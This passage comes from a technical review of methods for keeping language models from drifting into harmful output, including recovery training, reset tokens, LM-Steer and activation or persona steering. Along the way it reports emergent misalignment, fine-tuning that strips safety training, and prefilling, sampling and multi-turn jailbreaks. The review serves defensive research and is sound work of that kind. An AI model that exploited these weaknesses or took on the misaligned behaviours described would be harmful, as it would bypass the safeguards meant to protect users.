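Training can also unintentionally make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart in a model's hidden states. *Q-realign* (2026) reports that this happened as fine-tuning made models more harmful. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) found a similar loss of separation in Llama-2-7b-chat after medical fine-tuning. It measured separation at layer 13 on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, dividing the difference between the two group averages by the spread within the groups. If this ratio fell from 2 to 1, for instance, a simple cut-off between two bell-shaped groups would misclassify about 31% of prompts instead of 16%.

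In the medical model, this separation shrank along all three directions in hidden-state space that the study examined, but this did not explain which direction was useful for repairing the model. Adding one direction selectively affected harmful prompts, while adding another largely did not. This depended on how well the direction matched what the model writes into its hidden states for harmful prompts. A direction that distinguishes two groups well is therefore not necessarily a good one to change.

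In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task also misbehaves on unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained only on bad medical advice might begin to recommend fraud. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains that this goes beyond weaker refusals because the model's behaviour becomes worse across many kinds of prompts. Researchers have found the effect in several model families and sizes, and with different training methods, including one that trains only a single rank-1 adapter. They still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects.

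The rank-1 result is striking from a geometric point of view. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest form of LoRA, adds one product of two learned vectors, u and v, to a weight matrix W, so that for an input x the layer computes

W x + (v·x) u

The adapter's direct contribution is always a multiple of the same vector u, scaled according to the input. This makes it much like a steering vector built into the weights. Later layers can transform the addition in complicated ways, but adding a single direction at one point in the network is evidently enough to cause broad misbehaviour.

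Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow fine-tuning shifted the hidden states for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts in fairly similar directions. The shifts tended to be more similar when the two sets of prompts had more similar hidden states. This offers a partial explanation for why the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread to other subjects, since a change that the training prompts require also shifts the hidden states for other prompts.

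They could also use hidden states from before the fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterward. A developer could use these predictions to choose what to test. Preventing the loss of alignment was harder. For one fine-tuning task, they tried different learning schedules but found no strong case in which the model learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. Preventative steering, which changes hidden states during fine-tuning, is another attempt to block the shift. Recovery training is meant to teach a model to return to acceptable text.

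Models that behave equally well can also differ in their geometry. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Qwen1.5 models that had gone through the same safety training and behaved equally safely. Versions with earlier exposure to harmful material generally kept dangerous concepts more accessible in their hidden states, especially in the middle and later layers. When closely matched versions received the same harmful update, their behaviour also developed differently. So a developer who checks only the output after training could miss a difference that affects what later fine-tuning does.

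### Separation and the formula's inequality

None of these studies compared B·D with B·B before and after training, as the formula requires. The experiments therefore support the general idea that training can reduce harmful output by changing hidden states, but they do not test whether this works for the reason Johnson and Huo give.

Readers cannot infer the missing measurement from the separation that the studies report. In the worked example, widening the angle between B and D from 30 to 35 degrees is just enough to bring B·D below B·B if the lengths stay the same. If D becomes longer, B·D can remain above B·B. Even at 60 degrees, B·D exceeds B·B when D is more than twice as long as B. This is a practical concern because Zou and colleagues observed growth in length, although normalisation would remove some of it.

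The earlier point that distance is a poor guide applies to Simko and colleagues' loss too. Suppose the loss used straight-line distance with both margins set to 1, and training moved all the harmful states from (0.866, 0.5) to (2, 0.5) while B stayed where it was. The harmful states would then be 1.13 from their old position and 1.28 from B. Both loss terms would be zero, so training would make no further correction. But A·D would be 0.61 and A·B would be 0.31, so the formula would predict undesirable output from the start.

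The studies also differ in what they average. Several compare harmful with harmless requests, whereas B and D stand for desirable and undesirable answers. A model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and still give a harmful answer the highest score.

The before-and-after comparison suggested earlier for safety training would also work for rerouting. Emergent misalignment would provide the opposite test, because the gap between A·D and A·B, or between B·D and B·B, should rise. Any fine-tuning moves the vectors somewhat, so this test would need a second model fine-tuned on comparable but harmless data, as in the comparisons in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

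## Experiments with training a model to stay on course or recover

Researchers can also train directly on what a model writes after it has begun an answer. Some experiments try to make a transition rarer or later, which would correspond to a higher n*. Others teach the model to return to desirable output after a transition. Most of these experiments use losses that depend on token probabilities, so any change in the geometry is a side effect.

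### Repetition as an early case

The ordinary training loss does little to single out tokens that would start a loop. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a second term that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens:

loss = −log p(correct token) − α × sum over unwanted tokens c of log(1 − p(c))

With α = 1, an unwanted token adds 2.3 to the loss if its probability is 0.9, but 0.1 if its probability is 0.1. In the basic version, the unwanted tokens are all tokens already in the text, except the correct next token.

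This version trains only on human-written text, so the model never trains on its own repetitive output. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which the model is given 50 tokens and generates another 100 by greedy decoding. The loss then lowers the probability of every token in a repeated sequence.

| Training | Duplicate four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 44.2% | 25.6 |
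| Unwanted tokens in human text | 28.3% | 26.9 |
| Repetition in the model's own text | 13.7% | 25.4 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.7 |
| Human-written text | 0.6% | – |

Training on the model's own text took only 1,500 steps, helped more than the basic version, and did not make the model worse at predicting text. The same kind of training reduced duplicates in GPT-2 from 50.6% to 4.2%. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) later added reinforcement learning to the method.

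These percentages do not show when the loops began. A rate of 44% could mean that every text started looping about halfway through, or that almost half the texts looped from the start. The method is also harder to apply to harmful content, because a program can find repetition by comparing strings, but a token such as "flat" is unwanted in some sentences and correct in others.

### Why safety training may affect mainly the first tokens

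The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.8. Training can reduce the product from 0.4 to 0.0008 by lowering only the first probability, to 0.001. But if the first token appears anyway, the rest of the harmful answer still follows 80% of the time.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment and argue that it is common. They took 330 harmful requests and generated harmful answers to them with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. Then they gave each answer, token by token, to a model from before safety training and to its safety-trained version. At each position they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities for the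 next token:

KL = sum over tokens v of p_after(v) × log(p_after(v) / p_before(v))

This divergence is zero when training has changed nothing. If there were only two possible tokens and training raised the probability of one from 20% to 99%, it would be 1.54. For both Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

KL divergence measures how much the probabilities changed but not whether the change is useful. A model that responded to every harmful opening with random tokens would also score highly. Two intervention experiments by Qi and colleagues are therefore more convincing.

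In one experiment, researchers made models without safety training begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A model that had learned only how to begin a refusal would therefore look almost as safe as one with deeper training.

In the other, they fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama on 100 harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they added a penalty that mainly kept the probabilities of the answer's first five tokens close to their values before fine-tuning, the rate rose only to 4.6%, so protecting the start of the answer was enough to preserve most of the model's safety.

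Training methods offer a plausible explanation. People who write example answers rarely start with bomb-making instructions and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the model receives rewards for its own answers, so once nearly all of them begin with a refusal, it gets little feedback on what to do after a harmful beginning. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically. Under its assumptions, the first training update hardly changes the probabilities of late tokens, which keeps later updates at those positions small too.

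The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such evidence comes from selected models and settings. That evidence does not show that safety training never reaches a model's broader knowledge or reasoning.

### Practising recovery

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train on the missing examples. Each one contains a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The text switches abruptly, for instance from "Step 1: Gather phosphorus" to "I cannot fulfill your request." The loss is

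0.2 × −log p(refusal, given the request and k harmful tokens) + 0.8 × −log p(original answer, given an ordinary request)

The number of harmful tokens, k, is zero half the time and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. These tokens are only context, so the model does not learn to write them. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, together with ordinary requests answered by the original model. They then started the model's answers with harmful text and counted how often the rest was harmful.

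| Harmful tokens already in the answer | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also helped against attacks that did not write the opening of the model's answer. It reduced the success rate of attacks that varied the temperature and other sampling settings from 54.9% to 11.3%. Answer quality fell slightly, with the share of answers judged better than an older OpenAI model's dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

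All four openings in the table are shorter than the longest ones used in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained by this method on much longer openings. After 500 harmful tokens, the recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% for the original. It did not refuse noticeably more harmless requests. The effect of the training therefore extended well beyond 100 tokens, but it weakened with depth.

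They counted an answer as a refusal only if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared within the next 50 tokens, which could miss later refusals and answers that became harmless without refusing. Even so, a refusal rate that keeps falling with depth is not evidence that a model has the minimum chance of recovery it would need to fall outside Wolf and colleagues' theorem.

Other papers also report effects deep in the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, training in stages suppressed these tokens 2.7 times as much as standard training on pairs of better and worse answers. *SAVeR²* (2026) studied models that reason before answering and found that KL divergence was high throughout harmful examples but stayed low on general text.

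*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that harmful responses fell from 369 to 63 out of 384 after further training aimed at later positions. But when the same approach was used to repair models that fine-tuning had made less safe, attacks that supplied a harmful opening still worked 44.5% of the time.

Refusing is only one way to recover. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes a method that starts the model's reasoning with a deliberate error and uses reinforcement learning to reward a safe and helpful final answer. For harmless requests, such an answer is closer to a return to B than a refusal is, since a user who asks about vaccines needs correct information. According to the paper, the training improved safety and reduced unnecessary refusals without making the reasoning longer.

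### A token that discards the answer

When a model refuses partway through an answer, the user can still read the harmful text it has already written. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a special reset token when an answer becomes unsafe. The model then starts again, and the program shows the user only the text after the token.

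In the first of two training steps, a classifier finds an opening of an unsafe answer that is long enough to be recognisably unsafe. The model learns to follow this opening with the reset token and a safe answer. The loss excludes the unsafe opening, as in Qi and colleagues' method.

The second step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse one. In some pairs, both answers share an unsafe opening, and the better one resets while the worse one continues. In the others, the better answer is safe throughout, while the worse one opens safely, resets and then becomes unsafe. This second kind of pair is meant to teach the model not to reset without a reason.

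Zhang, Chi and colleagues compared the results with models trained on the same data without resets.

| | Gemma-2-2B without reset | Gemma-2-2B with reset | Llama-3-8B without reset | Llama-3-8B with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, greedy decoding | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Unsafe answers, temperature 1 | 25.2% | 7.6% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| Unsafe answers after a compliant opening | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
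| Conversation test (out of 10) | 5.20 | 4.96 | 6.68 | 7.12 |

Most of the effect came from the second step. After the first step alone, Llama reset on only 0.2% of the safety prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 4.8%. After both steps, it reset on 49.9% of them. Since the model without resets gave unsafe answers to only about 5% of these prompts, many resets probably discarded harmless text. In one example, the model refused, reset, and then refused again.

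On the safety prompts, users had to wait about one second longer for the first usable token, and the system produced 12% fewer usable tokens per second. Slightly lowering the reset token's score removed most of this slowdown and kept safety at a similar level, but lowering it a lot doubled the rate of unsafe answers. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests, so the average slowdown in a real service would be much smaller. But the program has to hold back text until a reset is unlikely, or users will see text that the model later discards.

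Some answers were unsafe even under greedy decoding, in line with Huo and Johnson's argument about chance. In the models without resets, sampling at temperature 1 more than doubled the number of unsafe answers, so lowering the temperature would have prevented many of them, though not all.

A reset does not increase n*. The transition happens at the same point, and the program hides it. The discarded text also remains in the model's context, where it can still affect the new answer. In the worked example with three B's before D, inserting a reset vector of (0, −1) after the D makes the head choose B next. The head then uses that B as the basis for comparison, and the following output is D again. This reset vector is invented, and Zhang, Chi and colleagues found that real models' answers after a reset were almost always safe. The calculation still shows why a test should continue well past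 recovery.

Discarding a long answer because of one bad sentence is wasteful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes going back to any point in the text and replacing only the part that breaks a rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) simplifies this by using one token for the type of violation and another for how far to go back.

### Training on whole conversations

A model can pass tests of single answers and still give unsafe responses later in a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three open models with a simulated user who kept pursuing one of two harmful goals. The models were mostly safe on the first turn, but the share of safe responses fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. The study measured this decline but did not train the models to prevent it.

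Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, did train against it, using Qwen2.5-VL models, which accept both images and text. First the models learned from safe and helpful example conversations. Then a second model acted as the user and adapted each attack to the latest reply. The training scored every reply from 0 to 1 and gave the whole conversation the reward

λ × lowest score + (1 − λ) × average score

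where λ lies between 0 and 1. The first term prevents nine good replies from hiding one bad reply. By itself, it would treat a failure on turn 2 the same as one on turn 10. The average provides a reason to delay a lasting transition. With λ = 0.5 and ten turns, a model that scores 1 until it fails and 0 from then on receives 0.1 if it fails after two turns and 0.4 if it fails after eight.

The test conversations had 1 to 10 turns, averaging 6.3. The 7-billion-weight model's safety score rose from 24.7 to 64.9 and its helpfulness score from 46.5 to 72.4, so the safety improvement did not come from refusing everything. Hu and colleagues report that the remaining failures moved to later turns. This is the closest result in this group to a higher n*. But the test conversations came from much the same process as the training conversations, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that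 style of attack.

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a harmless form of drift that is easier to study, in which a model playing a patient, a student or a chat partner falls out of character. For example, a model playing a depressed patient might suddenly become cheerful after one exchange. Another model judged each line for consistency with the assigned character, and reinforcement learning used these judgements as rewards. Inconsistency fell by more than 55%. This supports the idea that training can help a model keep to a role, but it doesn't show that the model will stay safe, since a model could also play a dangerous character consistently.

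*Point of Order* (2025) measured how much the recognisability of speakers changed between the early and late parts of long simulated public meetings. Fine-tuning reduced the average change from 0.128 to 0.080, with an improvement in 12 of 18 comparisons. If each comparison were equally likely to improve or worsen, at least 12 would improve about 12% of the time, so the evidence is modest. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) uses geometry in training, with a loss that pulls the hidden state toward the vector of the correct response at every turn.

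Long conversations take a lot of resources to produce, so some researchers train on single exchanges and hope that the effect carries over to longer ones. *TRACE* (2026) takes this approach and tests the result on attacks over several turns. Such tests need many conversations. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) used only five, and its model failed in two of them while the comparison model failed in three. A difference of one conversation is almost no evidence about which method is better.

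Training may not always be necessary. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B gradually broke its word limits over three turns while the user gave conflicting instructions. After a reminder of the original rules on turn 4, it followed them again. This agrees with the single-head model, in which repeating the prompt keeps the output at B, but the example is only one short conversation about word limits.

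### Later transitions or fewer transitions?

Most of these experiments counted bad answers or averaged scores. Both Qi and colleagues and Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted harmful text at different positions in the answer. Their results show how recovery depends on depth, but not when the model would have started writing harmful text by itself. Among the training studies, only Hu and colleagues report a shift in when failures occurred.

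The distinction matters when applying a result to longer conversations. Two models could each fail in half of all ten-turn conversations, but in different ways. The first might have the same chance of failing on each turn, about 6.7%, while the second always fails within ten turns on certain subjects and never fails on the rest. A ten-turn test would give both models the same score. By turn 50, the first would have failed in 97% of conversations and the second still in only half.

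Researchers could distinguish these cases by recording the turn of the first failure in each conversation. For methods that teach recovery, they would also need to record how long the model stays on the desirable side after it recovers. Hu and colleagues' conversations last at most ten turns, too few to tell whether their training prevents the later failures or only postpones them.

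## Changing output embeddings and token scores during generation

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and intervene at the end of each generation step. Changing the output embeddings at that point is the most literal way to manipulate embedding geometry in real time, and it takes little compute because the earlier layers do not have to run again.

### Tokens that can never score highest

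The position of an output embedding can rule a token out completely. Take four tokens with the output embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (0.1, 0.1). The fourth vector is a weighted average of the other three:

(0.1, 0.1) = 11/30 × (1, 0) + 11/30 × (0, 1) + 8/30 × (−1, −1)

For any hidden state, the fourth token's score is therefore the same weighted average of the other three scores, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Under greedy decoding, this means no prompt can make the model choose the fourth token, apart from a tie when the hidden state is exactly zero.

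The same is true of any token whose output embedding lies inside the convex hull of the others. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains those other embeddings, here a triangle. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey proved this for any number of dimensions in *Stolen Probability* (2020). Sampling can still produce such a token, because it can draw tokens that do not score highest. In the example, a suitable hidden state gives the fourth token a probability of about 25%.

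Some models also add a bias to each token's score, a number that is specific to the token and does not depend on the text. A large bias can remove the limit. If the fourth token has a bias of 1 and the others have none, it scores highest whenever the hidden state is close to zero. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, therefore included the bias in their test, along with a maximum size for the hidden state. Demeter and colleagues argue that a bias doesn't remove the limit, and the biases were small in the models they trained.

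Demeter and colleagues illustrate the possible harm with the phrase "the United States of America". The last word is easy to predict, but a model whose embedding for "America" lay inside the hull could not give it a high probability. They trained small recurrent models with 50 to 200 dimensions and used an approximate method to find words inside the hull. In the weakest model, the 500 most favoured of these words had an average maximum probability of 0.004%, compared with 44% for words outside the hull. In the strongest, the figures were 40% and 97%.

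The effect shrinks as models improve and gain dimensions, and it nearly disappears in larger models. Grivas and colleagues tested 150 public models with an exact method. None of the seven language models, which included GPT-2, had a token that could never score highest. Of the 143 translation models, 13 did, but almost all the affected tokens were stray characters and other noise. They also found that 10,000 random vectors would not be expected to include any such token above about 30 dimensions, and the smallest GPT-2 has 768. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same check found no such tokens in two more language models.

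These tokens rarely arise by accident, but a developer could create one by replacing a token's output embedding with the average of all the others. Shortening the embedding is less reliable. If the other embeddings lie in a narrow cone, as in the translation model that Gao and colleagues examined, a hidden state pointing away from the cone gives them all negative scores. A very short embedding then gets the highest score because its score is close to zero. It is simpler to set the token's score to minus infinity, which also works under sampling.

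### Blocking a token does not block a meaning

Such a ban holds for every prompt, including one written by an attacker. Few other interventions offer this guarantee, but it covers only the banned token. If a developer bans "flat", GPT-2 can still use a different token for the same word, because it has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. It can also spell the word from shorter tokens, or write that the Earth is a disc. Grivas and colleagues say the tokens they found do little damage partly because a model can write the same words with other tokens. One of the two recognisable word stems among them was "erecti", and the translation model can write words containing it using other tokens.

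In the single-head model, banning a token may only delay the transition. With the vectors from the earlier worked example, the head produces three B's and then D, whose vector is (0.866, 0.500). Suppose the vocabulary also contains a second undesirable token at (0.83, 0.5), which might represent a near-synonym of D. If the developer bans D, the head produces 14 B's and then switches to the second token.

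The ban also removes desirable text, such as denials that the Earth is flat, so a useful adjustment has to account for context.

### LM-Steer

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, proposed a method that changes all the output embeddings together. Their method, LM-Steer, replaces each output embedding e with

e + εWe

where W is a square matrix learned from examples and ε is a number that the user sets at generation time. To learn W, they fix ε at 0.001 and raise the probability of texts with the wanted trait. If they also have texts with the opposite trait, they raise the probability of those with ε at −0.001. The rest of the model stays frozen. For GPT-2-large, W contains 1.6 million numbers, or 0.2% of the size of the model.

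A small invented W shows how this can affect the transition. Let We = (−e₂, 0), so that W moves a vector's second number to the first place and reverses its sign. B = (0.820, 0) does not change because its second number is 0, while D's first number falls by ε/2. The input vectors that the head compares and averages stay the same.

| ε | D's output embedding | Output after A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.866, 0.500) | three B's, then D |
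| 0.05 | (0.841, 0.500) | seven B's, then D |
| 0.1 | (0.816, 0.500) | B throughout |

Any ε above 0.092 prevents the transition if it is in place before D appears. Here too, reversing the transition takes more than preventing it, since after three B's and a D the user needs an ε of about 0.22 to bring the output back to B.

The new score of a token is the dot product of the hidden state h with e + εWe. One can move W to the other side of the dot product and get the same score:

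h·(e + εWe) = (h + εWᵀh)·e

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Changing every output embedding in this way is therefore equivalent to changing the final hidden state. Han and colleagues change the hidden state because it is faster and avoids altering the input embeddings in models that use the same table for input and output embeddings.

The formula also shows how LM-Steer differs from a ban. Its adjustment to a token's score is ε h·We, which depends on h and so on the context. W could in principle lower the score of "flat" in a sentence about the Earth and leave it alone in one about a roof. Adding a fixed steering vector s to the final hidden state cannot do this. It adds s·e to each token's score, and that number is the same in every context, so the vector amounts to a permanent list of bonuses and penalties. (Steering vectors added in earlier layers are different, because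 later layers process them together with the context.)

Han and colleagues prove that LM-Steer can turn any distribution over texts of limited length into any other. But the proof has little bearing on real models, because they are free to choose the model as well as W, and the model they construct has a separate dimension for every possible beginning of a text.

### Toxicity, sentiment and fluency

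Han and colleagues tested LM-Steer mainly on GPT-2, so the results are now of historical interest. To reduce toxicity, they learned W from online comments labelled as toxic or harmless. Each model then wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. An automatic scorer rated their toxicity from 0 to 1, and the table gives the highest rating among the 25, averaged over all prompts. Han and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2-large.

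| Method | Model size | Highest toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117 million | 0.527 | 25.5 |
| LM-Steer | 117 million | 0.296 | 36.9 |
| DExperts | 117 million | 0.302 | 38.2 |
| LM-Steer | 762 million | 0.249 | 28.3 |
| DExperts | 762 million | 0.314 | 32.4 |
| Fixed bonuses and penalties | 762 million | 0.270 | 18.3 |
| LoRA | 762 million | 0.365 | 21.1 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same model. LM-Steer reduced toxicity by almost half, but the text became noticeably less fluent. Han and colleagues chose the strength, ε, using the development data. Raising ε from 0.003 to 0.008 lowered toxicity from 0.419 to 0.306 but increased perplexity from 24.8 to 31.3. They settled on 0.005.

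Low perplexity can be misleading because repetitive text is easy to predict. One of the paper's examples at ε = 0.003 is just the question "What's on your mind?" repeated twice, which is harmless but useless.

The fixed bonuses and penalties performed almost as well as LM-Steer on toxicity, probably because toxic text uses distinctive words. Han and colleagues found that the words W affected most were largely insults such as "stupid" and "idiot". They acknowledge that the method deals with wording and would struggle with persuasion that involves reasoning. False statements are likely to be just as hard to prevent, since no word in "The Earth is flat" is suspicious by itself.

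Human readers found much less difference in toxicity than the automatic scorer measured. Four students compared 50 continuations from LM-Steer with 50 from unsteered GPT-2. They judged LM-Steer's less toxic in 24.5% of comparisons (49 judgements) and GPT-2's in 19.0% (38 judgements), and saw no difference in the rest. Even if all the judgements were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 28% of the time. Han and colleagues nevertheless describe LM-Steer as significantly less toxic than the baseline. The prompts were harmless, so many of the continuations may have been harmless with or without steering.

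The sentiment experiment is closer to an output transition because some prompts begin with the opposite sentiment to the target. The smallest GPT-2 never continued a negative prompt with positive text. With LM-Steer it did so 57% of the time, and on neutral prompts the share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 90%. Steering toward negative text reduced positive continuations of positive prompts from 99% to 57%. Changing the scores can therefore reverse a text's sentiment after it has begun, in either direction. But perplexity rose from 29 to more than 50 in both cases, and 20 tokens are too few to tell whether the new sentiment would have lasted.

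Context mattered more for sentiment than for toxicity. With GPT-2-large, fixed bonuses and penalties on token scores turned only 26% of negative prompts positive, compared with 41% for LM-Steer, and produced much less fluent text.

Beyond GPT-2, LM-Steer reduced toxicity in GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, from 0.364 to 0.265 without a loss of fluency. In the Pythia models, however, the toxicity that remained after steering rose from 0.208 at 14 million weights to 0.328 at 2.8 billion. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are harder to control.

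W can also be moved to another model. Han and colleagues learned a map between the two models' embeddings of 4,000 shared tokens and used it to convert W. The converted matrix still reduced toxicity, although less than one trained directly for that model. They used a tenth of the usual ε because the map is imprecise and larger values made the text unstable.

DExperts, a method from 2021, adjusts the scores without touching the embeddings. It uses two additional models, one trained on desirable text and one on undesirable text. At each step, both score the possible next tokens, and the program adds a multiple of the difference to the main model's scores:

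new score = old score + α × (score from desirable model − score from undesirable model)

The adjustment can therefore reflect anything the two additional models have learned about the text so far. In the smallest GPT-2, the method performed about as well as LM-Steer, and the gap between them was smaller than the variation between LM-Steer's training runs. Generation took about twice as long as with the unsteered model, compared with 1.24 times as long for LM-Steer.

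### Gap cooling

All of these methods require someone to specify the desirable direction through examples. At the end of their August 2025 paper, Johnson and Huo suggest gap cooling, which does not require this. It widens the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens when they come too close, which happens just before a transition, according to their theory. They report that gap cooling and a second method, temperature annealing, both improved performance on a simple GPT-2 benchmark. The main text refers to the supplement for details and gives no figures, so it does not show how large the improvement was or whether it involved harmful output.

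The rule is attractive because it acts only when the outcome is in doubt. The scores are also a sensible place to look for a shrinking gap. Johnson and Huo report in *PNAS Nexus* that the gaps between competing dot products grew by up to 617 times from the first layer to the penultimate layer. Some of this growth probably comes from longer vectors, as in Pythia-12B. The growth also means that the threshold for "too close" would have to be set separately for each model.

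But widening a gap strengthens whichever answer already leads. In the worked example, B leads D by 0.009 after two B's, and D leads B by 0.004 after three. Suppose the program adds 0.05 to the higher score whenever the gap is below 0.02. This raises B's score after two B's and D's score after three. Under greedy decoding, the output is the same as without the rule, because increasing the highest score never changes which score is highest.

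The rule does make a difference with sampling. At a temperature of 0.01, it raises the chance of B after two B's from 71% to more than 99%. One step later, it raises the chance of D from about 60% to more than 99%. Gap cooling therefore makes B more likely until the transition, and then makes the transition more likely. In effect, it lowers the temperature for only the two leading candidates.

The program would work better if it kept favoring the same answer, for example by giving B a permanent bonus once B's lead falls below 0.02. With a bonus of 0.03, the head produces 16 B's before D instead of three. A bonus of 0.05 prevents the transition to D, because D's lead over B never exceeds 0.038 as long as the text contains no D. This is close to what LM-Steer does, except that the bonus starts only when the gap narrows.

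That version works only if the leading candidate is desirable when the program steps in. If the labels in the earlier example are swapped, the head produces D three times and then switches to B for good. In that case, the same bonus of 0.05 would go to D and prevent the recovery. To avoid this, the program has to identify which candidate is B and which is D, and it could then support B directly without waiting for a close contest.

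Near-ties are also common in ordinary text. A model may give almost equal scores to "big" and "large", or to two equally good ways to begin a sentence, and a rule based only on the gap would treat these cases like an approaching transition. Reducing randomness at every near-tie could cause the repetition that Johnson, Huo and Li observed at low temperatures. A fair test would compare gap cooling with an ordinary temperature reduction that leaves the output equally varied.

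### Temperature annealing

Temperature annealing adjusts the sampling temperature to balance the risk of a transition against too much randomness. In the worked example, the best temperature depends on which answer leads. At the first step, B leads by 0.143, and the model would produce D 19% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 but almost never at 0.01. After four B's, D leads by 0.011, and the model would produce B 47% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 25% of the time at 0.01.

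A program should therefore keep the temperature low while B leads and raise it once D takes over. It would need to predict when that will happen, and n* could in principle provide the prediction. In reset-token experiments by Zhang, Chi and colleagues, sampling at temperature 1 made unsafe answers more common, which provides some support in real models for keeping the temperature low while B leads.

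The second half can achieve very little. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together but never reverses their order, so once D is the most likely token, the chance of B stays below 50% at every temperature. The chance of ten more B's in a row is then less than 0.1%.

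## Changing hidden states during generation

A program can also intervene before the model computes token scores, by changing the hidden state in a middle layer. This form of real-time manipulation fits Johnson and Huo's later measurements best. Researchers have tried it on many models, mostly to control traits such as flattery and less often to prevent a transition partway through a conversation.

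### Adding a vector and limiting a projection

Let h be the hidden state at the chosen layer and v a steering vector scaled to length one. The simplest operation adds the same multiple of v at every token:

h ← h + αv

A negative α weakens the trait. The alternative is to limit the projection h·v, which measures how far the hidden state extends in the direction of v. To keep the projection from falling below a limit τ, the program computes

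h ← h + max(0, τ − h·v) v

With a lower limit of τ = 5, a state with a projection of 3 moves by 2, and a state with a projection of 7 does not move. An upper limit works the same way with the signs reversed.

The earlier worked example, in which the single head produces three B's and then D, shows the difference. If v points along D − B, the head prefers B to D as long as the context vector's projection on v is negative. The projection is −0.285 at the start, −0.018 after two B's and 0.007 after three, when the output shifts to D. If the program keeps the projection at or below −0.01, the first three tokens are unchanged. At the fourth, the program moves the context vector by 0.017, and the output stays at B from then on.

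Subtracting a fixed 0.1 along v at every step would also prevent the transition. But if the program starts only after the first D, the projection has already reached 0.169, and subtracting 0.1 is not enough. The limit still brings the output back to B because it removes as much as necessary. This advantage is less certain in a real model, since later layers can rebuild what the program removed and v is only an estimate of the right direction.

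### One vector, used during generation or during training

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, is the closest match to Johnson and Huo's proposal because it uses the same vector to intervene both during generation and during training. Each vector represents a trait, such as malice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (inventing facts). To obtain a vector, the researchers start from a description of the trait, prompt the model both to show it and to suppress it, and take the difference between the average hidden states in the two cases.

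*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) describes the two uses of the vector. A program can subtract it during generation, or a developer can add it while fine-tuning the model and leave it out afterward. The second use is called preventative steering.

Adding an undesirable trait's vector to the hidden states during training can, counterintuitively, make the model learn less of the trait. Suppose the training data would normally push the hidden states 3 units along the vector. If the program supplies 2 of those units, training only has to change the weights enough to supply the remaining 1. Once the program stops adding the vector, the model has moved 1 unit toward the trait instead of 3. Real training is messier, but the added vector still lets the model fit the data without its weights having to change to produce the trait.

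In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi compared the two uses on a practical task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts newer than its training data, each phrased in 20 ways. Such training can make a model hallucinate more, because its earlier training supported neither the new facts nor made-up ones. Chen and Arditi then chose the steering strength that returned hallucination to its original level.

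| | Hallucination score (0 to 100) | Correct on new facts | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 20 | 6% | – |
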